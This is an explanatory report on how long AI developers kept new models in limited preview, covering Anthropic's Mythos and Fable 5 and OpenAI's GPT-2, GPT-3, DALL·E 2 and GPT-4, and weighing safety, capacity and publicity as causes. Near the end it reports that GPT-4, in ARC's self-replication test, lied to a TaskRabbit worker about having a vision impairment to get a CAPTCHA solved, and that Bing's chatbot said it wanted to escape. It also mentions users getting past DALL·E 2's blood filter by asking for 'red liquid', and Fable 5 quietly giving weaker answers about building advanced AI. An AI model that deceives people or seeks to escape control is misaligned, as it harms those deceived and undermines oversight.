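Fable 5 was generally available from 9 June, because anyone could buy access through the API that day. Subscription plans included it until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for their usage. Anthropic promised to extend that period "if capacity allows" and to make the model a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough capacity. These explicit capacity conditions affected what subscribers paid, not whether they could use the model.

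The terms later changed. Anthropic had to withdraw both models within days because of a US export-control order, Quartz (2026) reported. After they returned, the company kept Fable 5 in its subscriptions until 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. From 20 July, the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans included it for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance. Customers on the cheaper Pro plan got a one-time $100 credit and then paid by use.

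The Decoder described this as a reversal, since Anthropic had planned to remove the model from subscriptions altogether. It also reported that the company admitted demand had been hard to manage. Willison argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that Anthropic made its original plan because of concern about capacity, and that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the plan untenable. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. If he is right, a rival's product helped override a condition that Anthropic had stated purely in terms of capacity. Competition could put the same pressure on a safety condition.

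### Why Fable 5 is a successor

Mythos Preview was an earlier model than Fable 5, so the 63 days between their releases should not be counted as its preview interval. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) states that "the underlying model for Mythos and Fable 5 is the same", which is true of Mythos 5, released on the same day as Fable 5, but not of Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to existing partners as an upgrade and told them to expect it to be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases, at a much lower cost.

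The interval therefore has no end date for Mythos Preview and is zero for Fable 5. The 63 days are how long the public waited for a model of roughly the same general ability after the first selected organisations got one. The wait was 75 days if counted from 26 March, when Anthropic confirmed that customers were testing Mythos. There is no such figure for the most advanced hacking skills, because the public version doesn't offer them.

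The distinction depends partly on trusting Anthropic's account, because its launch post gives no details of how the training of Mythos 5 differed from that of Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 were just Mythos Preview with minor updates and a cheaper way of running it, the rule on small updates would apply and the right interval would be 63 days. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* calls the two new models updates of Mythos Preview, but a software update can be anything from a small fix to a complete replacement.

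### Mythos with unlimited servers

Anthropic would probably have kept Mythos Preview from the public even with unlimited servers on 8 April. The best evidence is how it released its next two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model and a price, so they should cost about the same to serve. Yet anyone can buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations. A shortage of computing power can't explain that difference, but Mythos 5's lack of cybersecurity safeguards can.

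Anthropic also lacked suitable safeguards in April. Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, had none that blocked requests for help with hacking. The danger was also real. Axios reported that in recent tests Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, found the risks credible and the delay reasonable. But Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote in May that outside analysis had cast doubt on how large the advance was.

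The safeguards may not have needed the full two months. Anthropic had run classifiers on earlier models for some time, and the solution it chose in June was fairly crude, since Fable 5 handed off most biology and chemistry questions whether or not they were dangerous. The company acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. Perhaps it could have done the same in April, but even a crude filter has to withstand determined attackers, and testing that takes time. It is unclear how many of the 63 days this work needed.

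### Mythos with perfect safeguards

A leaked Anthropic draft gives the strongest reason to doubt that the company would have opened Mythos Preview in April even with perfect safeguards. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* reported that Anthropic described Mythos in the draft as "very expensive" to serve and wrote that it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before anyone had accused it of hiding a capacity problem. It also discussed cybersecurity at length in the draft and proposed giving defenders a head start, so the draft supports both the safety and capacity explanations. However, it was only a draft, and the April condition that Willison quoted mentions safeguards but not efficiency.

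Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described a series of outages and stricter limits at peak hours. The company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, and the $100 million in credits for Glasswing was about a third of one percent of the April figure. Anthropic could clearly afford to serve 50 organisations, but this shows little about whether it could have served everyone.

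In a note to investors that week, OpenAI claimed a growing advantage over Anthropic in computing capacity, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts. It also cited a report by Thompson, who had suggested that limited computing power might have influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos.

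The note therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors and had no inside knowledge of the Mythos decision that Ghaffary reported. The capacity figure for Anthropic is a competitor's estimate and is hard to interpret without knowing how many customers each company had to serve. Treating OpenAI and Thompson as independent sources also counts one suggestion twice.

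Thompson's argument is better than OpenAI's use of it. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, he explained the shortage as an opportunity cost, because every chip that runs Mythos for one customer is unavailable to another. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee would have made this worse, because they can use a costly model heavily without paying more. The terms for Fable 5 later supported him on that point. Anthropic opened the API, where customers pay for each token, and rationed use under subscriptions.

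Limited capacity may explain why Anthropic didn't want Mythos in its subscriptions, but it doesn't fully explain why customers Anthropic hadn't chosen couldn't buy access at any price. A company that is short of servers can open its API to everyone at a high price instead of choosing customers by hand. Anthropic had already set a high price for Mythos Preview, five times what it later charged for Opus 4.8. Opening the API to everyone at that price would have counted as general availability under the rule for preview intervals.

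At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to admit roughly 70 more organisations, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. Officials reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them without interfering with the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

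Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "compute is not a constraint". The spokesperson was responding to a report about a few dozen additional organisations, though people have quoted the remark as a general denial. The claim holds up fairly well for a group that size, since Anthropic announced a month later that it was expanding the programme to around 200 organisations. It doesn't show that the company could have served millions of people, and the capacity terms Anthropic published for Fable 5 in June suggest that it couldn't, at least not on a flat monthly fee.

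Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller explanation of the company's shortage of computing power in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He denied having bought too little "by any reasonable standard", but the company had planned for growth of ten times a year, or about 1.8 times a quarter, and its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If demand for computing grew in step with revenue, it was about 70% above the plan by the end of March. Amodei thought that a company in this position could usually get more capacity within "a month or two", about as long as the public waited for Fable 5.

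The fall in price fits the same account. Anthropic wrote in March that it must make Mythos more efficient, and in June it sold a comparable model for 60% less. The lower price doesn't prove that costs fell, because Anthropic could have accepted a smaller profit. But if the new model was that much cheaper to run, the obstacle in the leaked draft and the one in the April announcement disappeared at about the same time, so we can't tell from the release date which had held the model back. Capacity alone might have been enough to delay a general release, and it would very likely have kept Mythos out of ordinary subscriptions.

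### Mythos without publicity

Thompson also thought publicity played a part. He wrote of Anthropic's "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" approach and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf. Critics had similarly accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2 in 2019. An OpenAI executive went further in an internal memo, writing that Anthropic's strategy rested on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to the newsletter Universe of AI, which cited a CNBC report. She was writing to rally her staff against a competitor, and the quoted remarks contain no evidence about why Anthropic restricted Mythos.

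Some evidence suggests that Anthropic used early access to attract customers. The documents that leaked in March included plans for a retreat at an English country house, where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan described the retreat as part of a drive to sell to big corporations. But the plans did not name Mythos, and a company can show customers an unfinished product without delaying its release to do so.

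Thompson suggested a subtler commercial benefit. If fewer people can use a model, competitors have fewer chances to distil it, and Anthropic can go on charging high prices. Fable 5's classifiers partly support this, because they block distillation as well as hacking. Anthropic's stated reason was that a copied model might lack safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects its income. The model gave weaker answers to questions about building advanced AI as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course after critics objected that it was doing this quietly. It is therefore unclear whether every restriction Anthropic presented as a safeguard was there to protect the public.

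Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. He has an interest in saying so, and the attention may have been worth more than he acknowledged. But for two months the company couldn't sell its best model to the programmers who made up much of its business, which makes marketing a less likely reason for withholding it.

Anthropic would probably have kept Mythos Preview from the public even if nobody had heard of it. The partners could have searched their software for flaws without press coverage. Secrecy might even have suited them better, since attackers learned from the announcement what was coming. Thompson himself supported using the model to find and repair flaws before criminals could exploit them. He thought that even if Mythos was not a major threat, some later model would be.

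## Previews held for safety: GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

Seven years before the dispute over Mythos, Dario Amodei went through a similar one at OpenAI. He was one of seven people credited with *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2 on 14 February of that year and explained why OpenAI would not publish the full model. Between then and September 2022, OpenAI limited access to GPT-2, its much larger successor GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2, each time giving safety as a reason.

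### GPT-2's four sizes

GPT-2 continued text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects that came up often in those pages, such as Brexit, and it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires under water. OpenAI still worried that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

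OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it published the weights of the smallest, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the larger weights, the training data and the training code.

| Parameters | Public release in 2019 | Earlier access for chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February | None announced |
| 355 million | May | None announced |
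| 774 million | August | From May |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | From May |

Coverage from early 2019 gives the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters because OpenAI first published those figures and later changed them.

The public waited 264 days from the first release, in February, for the full-size model OpenAI had described then. The preview of that model was shorter, because in February OpenAI had not announced that any outsider could use it. OpenAI announced in an update dated only "May 2019" that it was sharing the two largest sizes with AI and security researchers. The update mentions a conference "next week" that began on 6 May, so it appeared in the first days of the month. The preview of the 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore lasted about 185 days from that announcement.

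### Learning about a large model from a small one

OpenAI called this plan "staged release" in the May update. In its technical report, which VentureBeat quoted in August, the company said it would "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". Larger models wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful to spammers and propagandists. If people misused a small model, the company would learn of it while the damage was limited and could withhold the next larger model.

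Before releasing the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help that required, and how soon others might build and publish a similar model. It also considered evidence of actual use, demand for beneficial uses, and advice from outside experts. It didn't say how it weighed these factors or what result would have stopped the release.

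A weakness of the plan was that a lack of misuse of a small model might only mean that the model wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. Suppose spammers can make money only from a program whose messages pass as human nine times in ten. A model that manages six in ten would attract no spammers, so releasing it would not reveal the risk of a model that manages nine. OpenAI partly solved this problem by sharing the unreleased sizes with partners, who could test the largest model directly. Much of what OpenAI learned about that model before publishing it came from these tests.

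### Results of the GPT-2 studies

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University studied whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In results that OpenAI summarised in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. The model alone would probably have done worse, because a person had generated the samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

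A later Cornell survey made OpenAI less cautious. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full-size model, according to OpenAI's November post announcing the final release. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI concluded that publishing the largest model would add little to the danger from the one already available.

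That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but they don't measure how much effort it takes to produce the text. In May OpenAI had written that the largest model generated coherent text more easily. If one model needs ten attempts to produce a convincing article and another needs two, readers surveyed on each model's best articles could rate them the same, even though the second model takes far less effort to abuse. The scores could also have flattened because readers rarely give any article much more than 7, and the November post has no score for human writing to compare with.

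Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Automated detectors often failed to recognise this text as synthetic, but the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The researchers showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but did not find any who had.

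OpenAI had two more university partners. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors still worked after someone fine-tuned GPT-2 on a specialised subject. The November announcement gives no results from either university. It describes OpenAI's own bias evaluation, which the company acknowledged was not comprehensive.

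A reliable detector of machine-written text would have been a useful safeguard. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Existing methods had accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and did worse if someone had fine-tuned the generator. The company then trained another language model, RoBERTa, to tell the full-size GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. This detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text.

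The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters because most writing is human. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95% accuracy, it correctly flags 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human. At 99.9%, it wrongly flags 990 human posts, and about one in eleven flagged posts is human.

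OpenAI agreed that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, but still published it, even though doing so could help people evade it. It also gave detection as a reason to publish the full-size model, since detectors trained on larger models' output were more accurate and robust. Researchers didn't strictly need the weights to train such detectors, because OpenAI had been publishing samples of the largest model's output since May.

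Finally, OpenAI looked for misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for such uses and no actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. OpenAI did not host the model, so it had no record of requests to search. At that point, the public also had only the three smaller sizes of the model.

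### Objections to withholding GPT-2

Some critics thought the delay was pointless because others could build the same model. OpenAI expected this, but argued in February that its strategy would at least limit how many organisations could publish such a model at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it justified releasing the 355-million-parameter model by arguing that many groups could already train something similar, so withholding it would achieve little. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

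OpenAI's best reply was that others had followed its example. As of August, nobody had published a model of GPT-2's full size. Hugging Face had declined to release the large version of a conversational system based on GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back the larger versions of Grover, their news-writing model, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had published only a small version of its text generator. If these groups would otherwise have released their larger models, OpenAI's example kept capable models from the public for longer than its own delay could have.

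That benefit had ended by November, when language models larger than GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its original schedule anyway, to give the AI community a test case of a full staged release. The test case may have been useful for later models, but withholding GPT-2 during the last part of the delay could have prevented very little harm.

Others called the decision a publicity stunt. VentureBeat reported this charge in August, noting that OpenAI had changed its nonprofit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI did not answer the charge directly in any of its posts about GPT-2 that year. Attention certainly helped the company, but it could have had that in February without spending the next nine months on partnerships, detectors and three more releases. The investment also came months after the decision, so it is weak evidence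 of OpenAI's motive.

Advocates of open research had the more practical objection that scientists without the money to train a large model couldn't check OpenAI's results or study the model's faults. OpenAI offered them the smaller models and about 250,000 text samples for each size and setting. It also wrote a standard legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models. But researchers can't fine-tune a model or examine its internal workings using text samples alone. OpenAI named only four research organisations as partners, and everyone else had to wait for the public releases.

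A post on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made a case for releasing the full GPT-2 model because that side had received little careful thought. The post, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), left open whether OpenAI should have released it and agreed that judging the danger required people from several fields. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. In response to comparisons between GPT-2 and Photoshop, which also makes fakes possible, it argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

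### How far safety decided GPT-2's timing

OpenAI initially staged GPT-2's release for safety reasons. It named the harms it feared, gave researchers the larger models to study, and published what they found. A shortage of computers can't explain the delay, since OpenAI was not hosting the model.

The end of the GPT-2 hold fits the definition less well. OpenAI cited two findings about harm, the small rise in credibility and the lack of observed misuse, but it had set no threshold for either. The one safeguard for which it had named a standard fell far short. In August it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind, so release was the default. A plan that keeps the model closed until it passes a test is stricter, because missing evidence then delays the release instead of letting it proceed.

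### GPT-3's private beta

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 112 times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered the model only through an API. It began admitting outside developers on 11 June 2020 and removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, a preview interval of 525 days. Until then, OpenAI chose who could use GPT-3, although VentureBeat described it as "publicly available since 2020".

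Applicants filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access. According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, tens of thousands of people were soon waiting, and OpenAI admitted them in batches while monitoring what they did. In the OpenAI forum thread *Dall-e 2 wait-list question*, one applicant recalled waiting seven months.

OpenAI did not publish an admission rate, but its *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported in March, nine months after the launch, that tens of thousands of developers were using the platform. If that means at least 20,000, OpenAI had admitted an average of at least about 500 a week. Through these developers' products, GPT-3's writing reached many people OpenAI had not approved. More than 300 applications used the model by then, and it was generating 4.5 billion words a day.

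During the GPT-3 beta, OpenAI trained a series of models to follow instructions more closely, offered versions meant to answer questions more truthfully, gave developers a free filter for harmful text, and reviewed applications before they went live. When OpenAI (2021) announced the end of the waitlist, it cited these safeguards as the "safety progress" that allowed it to open GPT-3 to more developers.

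OpenAI tightened some rules on the same day, prohibiting adult content, for instance, because its systems could not yet reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable uses. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that developers could now experiment immediately but still needed approval to run a product at scale. Moving OpenAI's main check from initial access to product launch was sensible, since a product with a million users can do more harm than one developer trying out prompts.

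GPT-3's beta partly meets the definition of safety staging. OpenAI screened applicants, built safeguards while access was limited, and cited those safeguards when it opened the model. But it published no test that the safeguards had to pass. Peter Welinder, the company's vice president for products, told Axios that the rate of misuse had been "really, really low", but gave no number. Outsiders couldn't tell from this whether the safeguards had been good enough a year earlier or were still inadequate.

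During the beta, approved customers could sell products built on GPT-3 while researchers were still studying its faults, including a tendency to associate Muslims with violence. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) recalled an interview in which Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team acknowledged that the company had allowed commercial use and bias research at the same time, and said that perhaps this should change for future models. More customers meant more revenue, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to end the waitlist. The 525-day interval is therefore a poor measure of how long the safety work took, although none of this makes that work a pretence.

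### DALL·E 2's first users

Before releasing DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers in February 2022 to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. Vox reported that OpenAI did so and also forbade commercial use.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022, the date of Kahn's news story *Move over, Photoshop* (2022), and removed the waitlist on 28 September, 175 days later. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the start of the preview to April in its text but to March in its timeline. In an archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022), the timeline says April, and most of the other entries are also a month later than on the current page, so the error probably arose when OpenAI changed its website.

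| Date in 2022 | Who could get access | Approximate pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | About 200 outsiders and 200 OpenAI employees | Capped at 400 people |
| 18 May | People on the waitlist | Up to 1,000 a week |
| 20 July | A million people on the waitlist | About 150,000 a week on average |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | No waitlist |
| 3 November | Developers, through the API | Public beta |

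The July pace is an estimate. OpenAI had admitted roughly 10,000 people by then and had more than 1.5 million active users ten weeks later. If developer access were the end point, the interval would be 211 days, because OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) is dated 3 November.

Analytics India Magazine reported that DALL·E 2's first users included 165 "company friends", such as board members, some Microsoft employees, and friends and relatives of staff, but only a few researchers and ten artists and other creative workers. People close to the company are unlikely to misuse its product, which keeps a preview safe but makes it less informative as a safety test.

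OpenAI limited the DALL·E 2 preview to no more than 400 users so that its staff could look at the generated images themselves and study possible misuse. The limit depended on how fast people could review images, so adding servers would not have removed it. To admit many more users, OpenAI first needed automatic systems that could do most of the checking.

### Safeguards and the rate of admission

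In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of downloaded or shared images, or fewer than about one in 6,700. Joanne Jang, the product manager, wrote that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week while it worked on its safety system, and hoped to go faster as it grew more confident in the safeguards.

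These figures are much more useful than "really, really low", but they cover only the violations that OpenAI's systems detected, among users it had mostly picked by hand. By September people were making 2 million images a day. If they shared or downloaded all of them and broke the rules as often as the preview users had, reviewers would have had to check up to 1,000 flagged images a day and confirm up to 300 violations. A small team could handle that, but the public might well break the rules more often than the preview users did, and the workload would rise in proportion.

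At 1,000 people a week, admitting a million people to DALL·E 2 would have taken 19 years. Before it raised the rate in July, OpenAI blocked attempts to depict public figures and uploads of photographs with realistic faces, and made its filters for violent, sexual and political images more accurate. During the first weeks, it had only asked users not to share realistic pictures of faces.

The company also changed how DALL·E 2 depicted people. The model had mostly drawn white men when asked for a lawyer, and women when asked for a nurse. Before the preview, OpenAI had made one such bias worse by filtering sexual images out of the training data, which led the model to generate fewer women. In July it introduced a technique that applied when a request mentioned a person without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included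 people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI used images that early users had flagged to help design and test the technique. The company wrote that its other new safeguards had given it confidence to invite more people.

### Other reasons for DALL·E 2's waitlist

Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022), an NPR story from the day of the July expansion, reported that OpenAI had guarded the model closely for fear of disinformation, and that officials also worried the servers would "melt down" if too many people used them at once. During the research preview, the company had limited each user to 50 images a day to reduce the strain. In July it cut the free allowance to 50 requests in the first month and 15 a month after that, and sold another 115 for $15, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Capacity therefore probably affected how quickly OpenAI admitted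 users from July on, and perhaps earlier.

Exclusivity also created excitement, according to the NPR story. Users posted their pictures for weeks while others queued, and a free imitation called DALL·E mini became popular. Vox reported that OpenAI had warned, in a document on DALL·E 2's risks, that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. That investment could shorten the time before someone releases a comparable model with fewer safeguards.

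OpenAI had close competitors. VentureBeat noted that Midjourney had opened its image generator to everyone in mid-July, within days of OpenAI's expansion, and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, had told Vox in the spring that some colleagues were eager to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up. By September, anyone OpenAI refused could use a competitor's generator, so the waitlist offered less protection and could lose OpenAI more business.

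OpenAI said it opened DALL·E 2 because real use had helped it improve its safety systems, including filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and new ways of detecting and stopping misuse. The preview up to July is the clearest case of safety staging among these three models, because outside testers had recommended it, the need for human review set the first limit, and OpenAI linked later admissions to specific safeguards. The last ten weeks are harder to classify. By then OpenAI had admitted more than a million people and was selling them images, so the remaining queue looks more like a way to manage growth than a safety test.

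OpenAI also had not announced what would end the queue. In July, NPR reported that it was unclear whether DALL·E 2 would ever be fully available to the public. Some known gaps in the safeguards remained. For example, the model refused to draw blood, but users could get much the same picture by asking for "red liquid". Hany Farid, who studies digital forgery at the University of California, Berkeley, expected people to find ways around the rules once a million more had access. Jang told NPR that there were still many "unknown unknowns".

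## Previews held for lack of computing capacity: GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

By the last weeks of DALL·E 2's waitlist, OpenAI seemed to be managing growth more than testing safety. When it released the language models GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, it said openly that some customers had to wait because it was short of computing capacity.

### How a developer runs out of chips

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token takes a new calculation with the model's parameters. The parameters are stored in the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and one copy of a very large model needs several chips. A copy can work on many conversations at once, but each conversation uses some of the chips' memory and time. When every copy is full, new requests have to wait.

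Long conversations cost more to serve because the model has to process the earlier messages as well as the newest one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, offered developers a standard version that could handle 8,192 tokens at once and another that could handle 32,768, or about 50 pages. The longer version cost twice as much per token, so filling it with text cost about $1.97, eight times as much as filling the standard version, which cost about $0.25.

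Demand tends to peak at launch, when curious people all try the model in the same few days. A developer could buy enough chips for that peak, but many of them would be idle a month later.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer has 1,000 servers, each of which can generate 1,000 tokens a second, and an average reply is 300 tokens long. The servers can produce 12 million replies an hour. In the busiest hour after launch, 4 million people want 12 replies each, or 48 million replies. The developer can serve only a quarter of that demand, and it can ration its capacity in several ways.

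| Method | People with access | What each person gets in the busiest hour |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 1 million | 12 replies |
| Rate limit | 4 million | 3 replies |
| Higher price | Those willing to pay it | As many replies as they pay for |
| None | 4 million | Slow replies and error messages |

If demand later halves and the developer doubles its servers, the shortage disappears and it can drop all of these measures.

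The servers produce the same 12 million replies whether the developer rations access with a waitlist, a rate limit or a high price. Only the waitlist puts the model in limited preview; with either of the others, it is generally available from the first day. A developer can therefore cut its preview interval to zero by replacing its waitlist with a strict rate limit, without adding any chips.

### GPT-4's months of private testing

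OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model during that time.

The company began recruiting outside experts in August and eventually worked with more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023), which interviewed some of them. For 50 people, that is 500 to 2,000 hours in total. No tester did more than about one full working week, so people may overestimate the amount of testing if they judge it by the length of the evaluation window.

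OpenAI changed GPT-4 in response to the testing. For example, after early versions gave expert testers advice on making dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected more training data to make the model refuse such requests. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without human help. In one exercise the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested could not replicate themselves effectively. But it could not fine-tune any version, and it never had access to the final one, which OpenAI acknowledged was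 better at some of the relevant skills. When OpenAI launched that version, seven months after training ended, ARC had still not tested it for this risk.

OpenAI also worried that launching GPT-4 would push competitors to move faster and lower their safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that a quieter announcement or another six months of waiting would reduce the acceleration, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

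None of this private testing counts towards the preview interval. OpenAI built many of GPT-3's safeguards while approved customers were using the model. With GPT-4, it did much more of that work before the announcement, which is why a 2025 press report could compare the testing of a later model, o3, with GPT-4's testing period.

### The developers' waitlist

On launch day, anyone with a $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription could use GPT-4, so its preview interval was zero. Developers had to join a waitlist for the API. OpenAI wrote that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and would admit developers gradually "to balance capacity with demand".

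OpenAI used every method in the table above. Besides the waitlist, it capped the number of messages subscribers could send and limited each admitted developer to 200 requests and 40,000 tokens per minute. It charged developers $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Using the full token allowance for 24 hours would have cost a developer at least $1,728.

These measures did not fully prevent overload. In the forum thread *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, an angry subscriber wrote that the cap had already fallen from 100 messages to 25. According to SlashGear's *ChatGPT Servers Go Down Again, New User Signups Suspended*, ChatGPT went down on 20 March, six days after the launch, and OpenAI seemed to have stopped selling new Plus subscriptions because of high demand. While sales were suspended, new customers could not get GPT-4 through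 ChatGPT.

Some organisations did not have to wait for access. The tutoring site Khan Academy was already using GPT-4 in Khanmigo at launch (AIwire, 2023). OpenAI also gave priority to developers who contributed evals, which are automated tests of a model's answers, according to its forum post *GPT-4 is OpenAI's most advanced system (and it's here...)*. OpenAI had to admit developers in some order anyway, and this one gave it information about the model's faults.

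On 6 July, 114 days after the launch, OpenAI ended the waitlist for existing paying customers by opening the standard version of GPT-4 to every API customer "with a history of successful payments". According to a help page quoted in the forum thread *NO GPT4 API Access even after paying for API subscription*, the minimum payment was $1. OpenAI wrote that millions of developers had asked for access by then. It planned to admit new developers by the end of July and then raise the rate limits "depending on compute availability". In the same post, it announced that it would retire many older models in January 2024, partly to make better use of its chips.

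The conditions are good evidence that OpenAI limited access because it lacked computing capacity. A $1 payment shows that a customer has a working credit card, but not what they intend to do with the model. When OpenAI ended GPT-3's waitlist in 2021, it credited progress on safety. This time it cited no findings about harm or new safeguards, and it made the next step depend on computing capacity.

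OpenAI headed this part of its post "GPT-4 API general availability", which was premature because a developer who opened an account on 7 July still could not buy access. Some developers were still waiting after the waitlist closed at the end of the month. On OpenAI's forum, a developer called Paul asked for GPT-4 because he had now spent more than $1. Someone replied that the offer covered only bills from before 6 July, and that new customers would get the model automatically as capacity became available, with "no set time scale". By the rule used for other models, the API preview therefore lasted at least 139 days, until 31 July, and probably somewhat longer.

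The shortage returned after GPT-4 became widely available. In November 2023 OpenAI again stopped selling Plus subscriptions because a surge in use after its developer conference had "exceeded our capacity", according to Altman, quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Stops New ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions Due to Demand*. In the forum thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, someone answering for OpenAI gave scarce computing power as the main reason for the message cap, then 40 messages every three hours.

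### Bing Chat

Some members of the public used a version of GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). At the time it said only that the chatbot ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model customised for search, but in March it confirmed that the model was GPT-4. Users admitted to the preview therefore had the model 35 days before ChatGPT subscribers did. GPT-4's preview interval is zero if measured from OpenAI's announcement of access, but 35 days is a defensible figure if Microsoft's preview is counted.

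More than a million people joined Bing's waitlist in the first 48 hours, according to MSPoweruser. Within days, users found the chatbot could behave strangely. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023).

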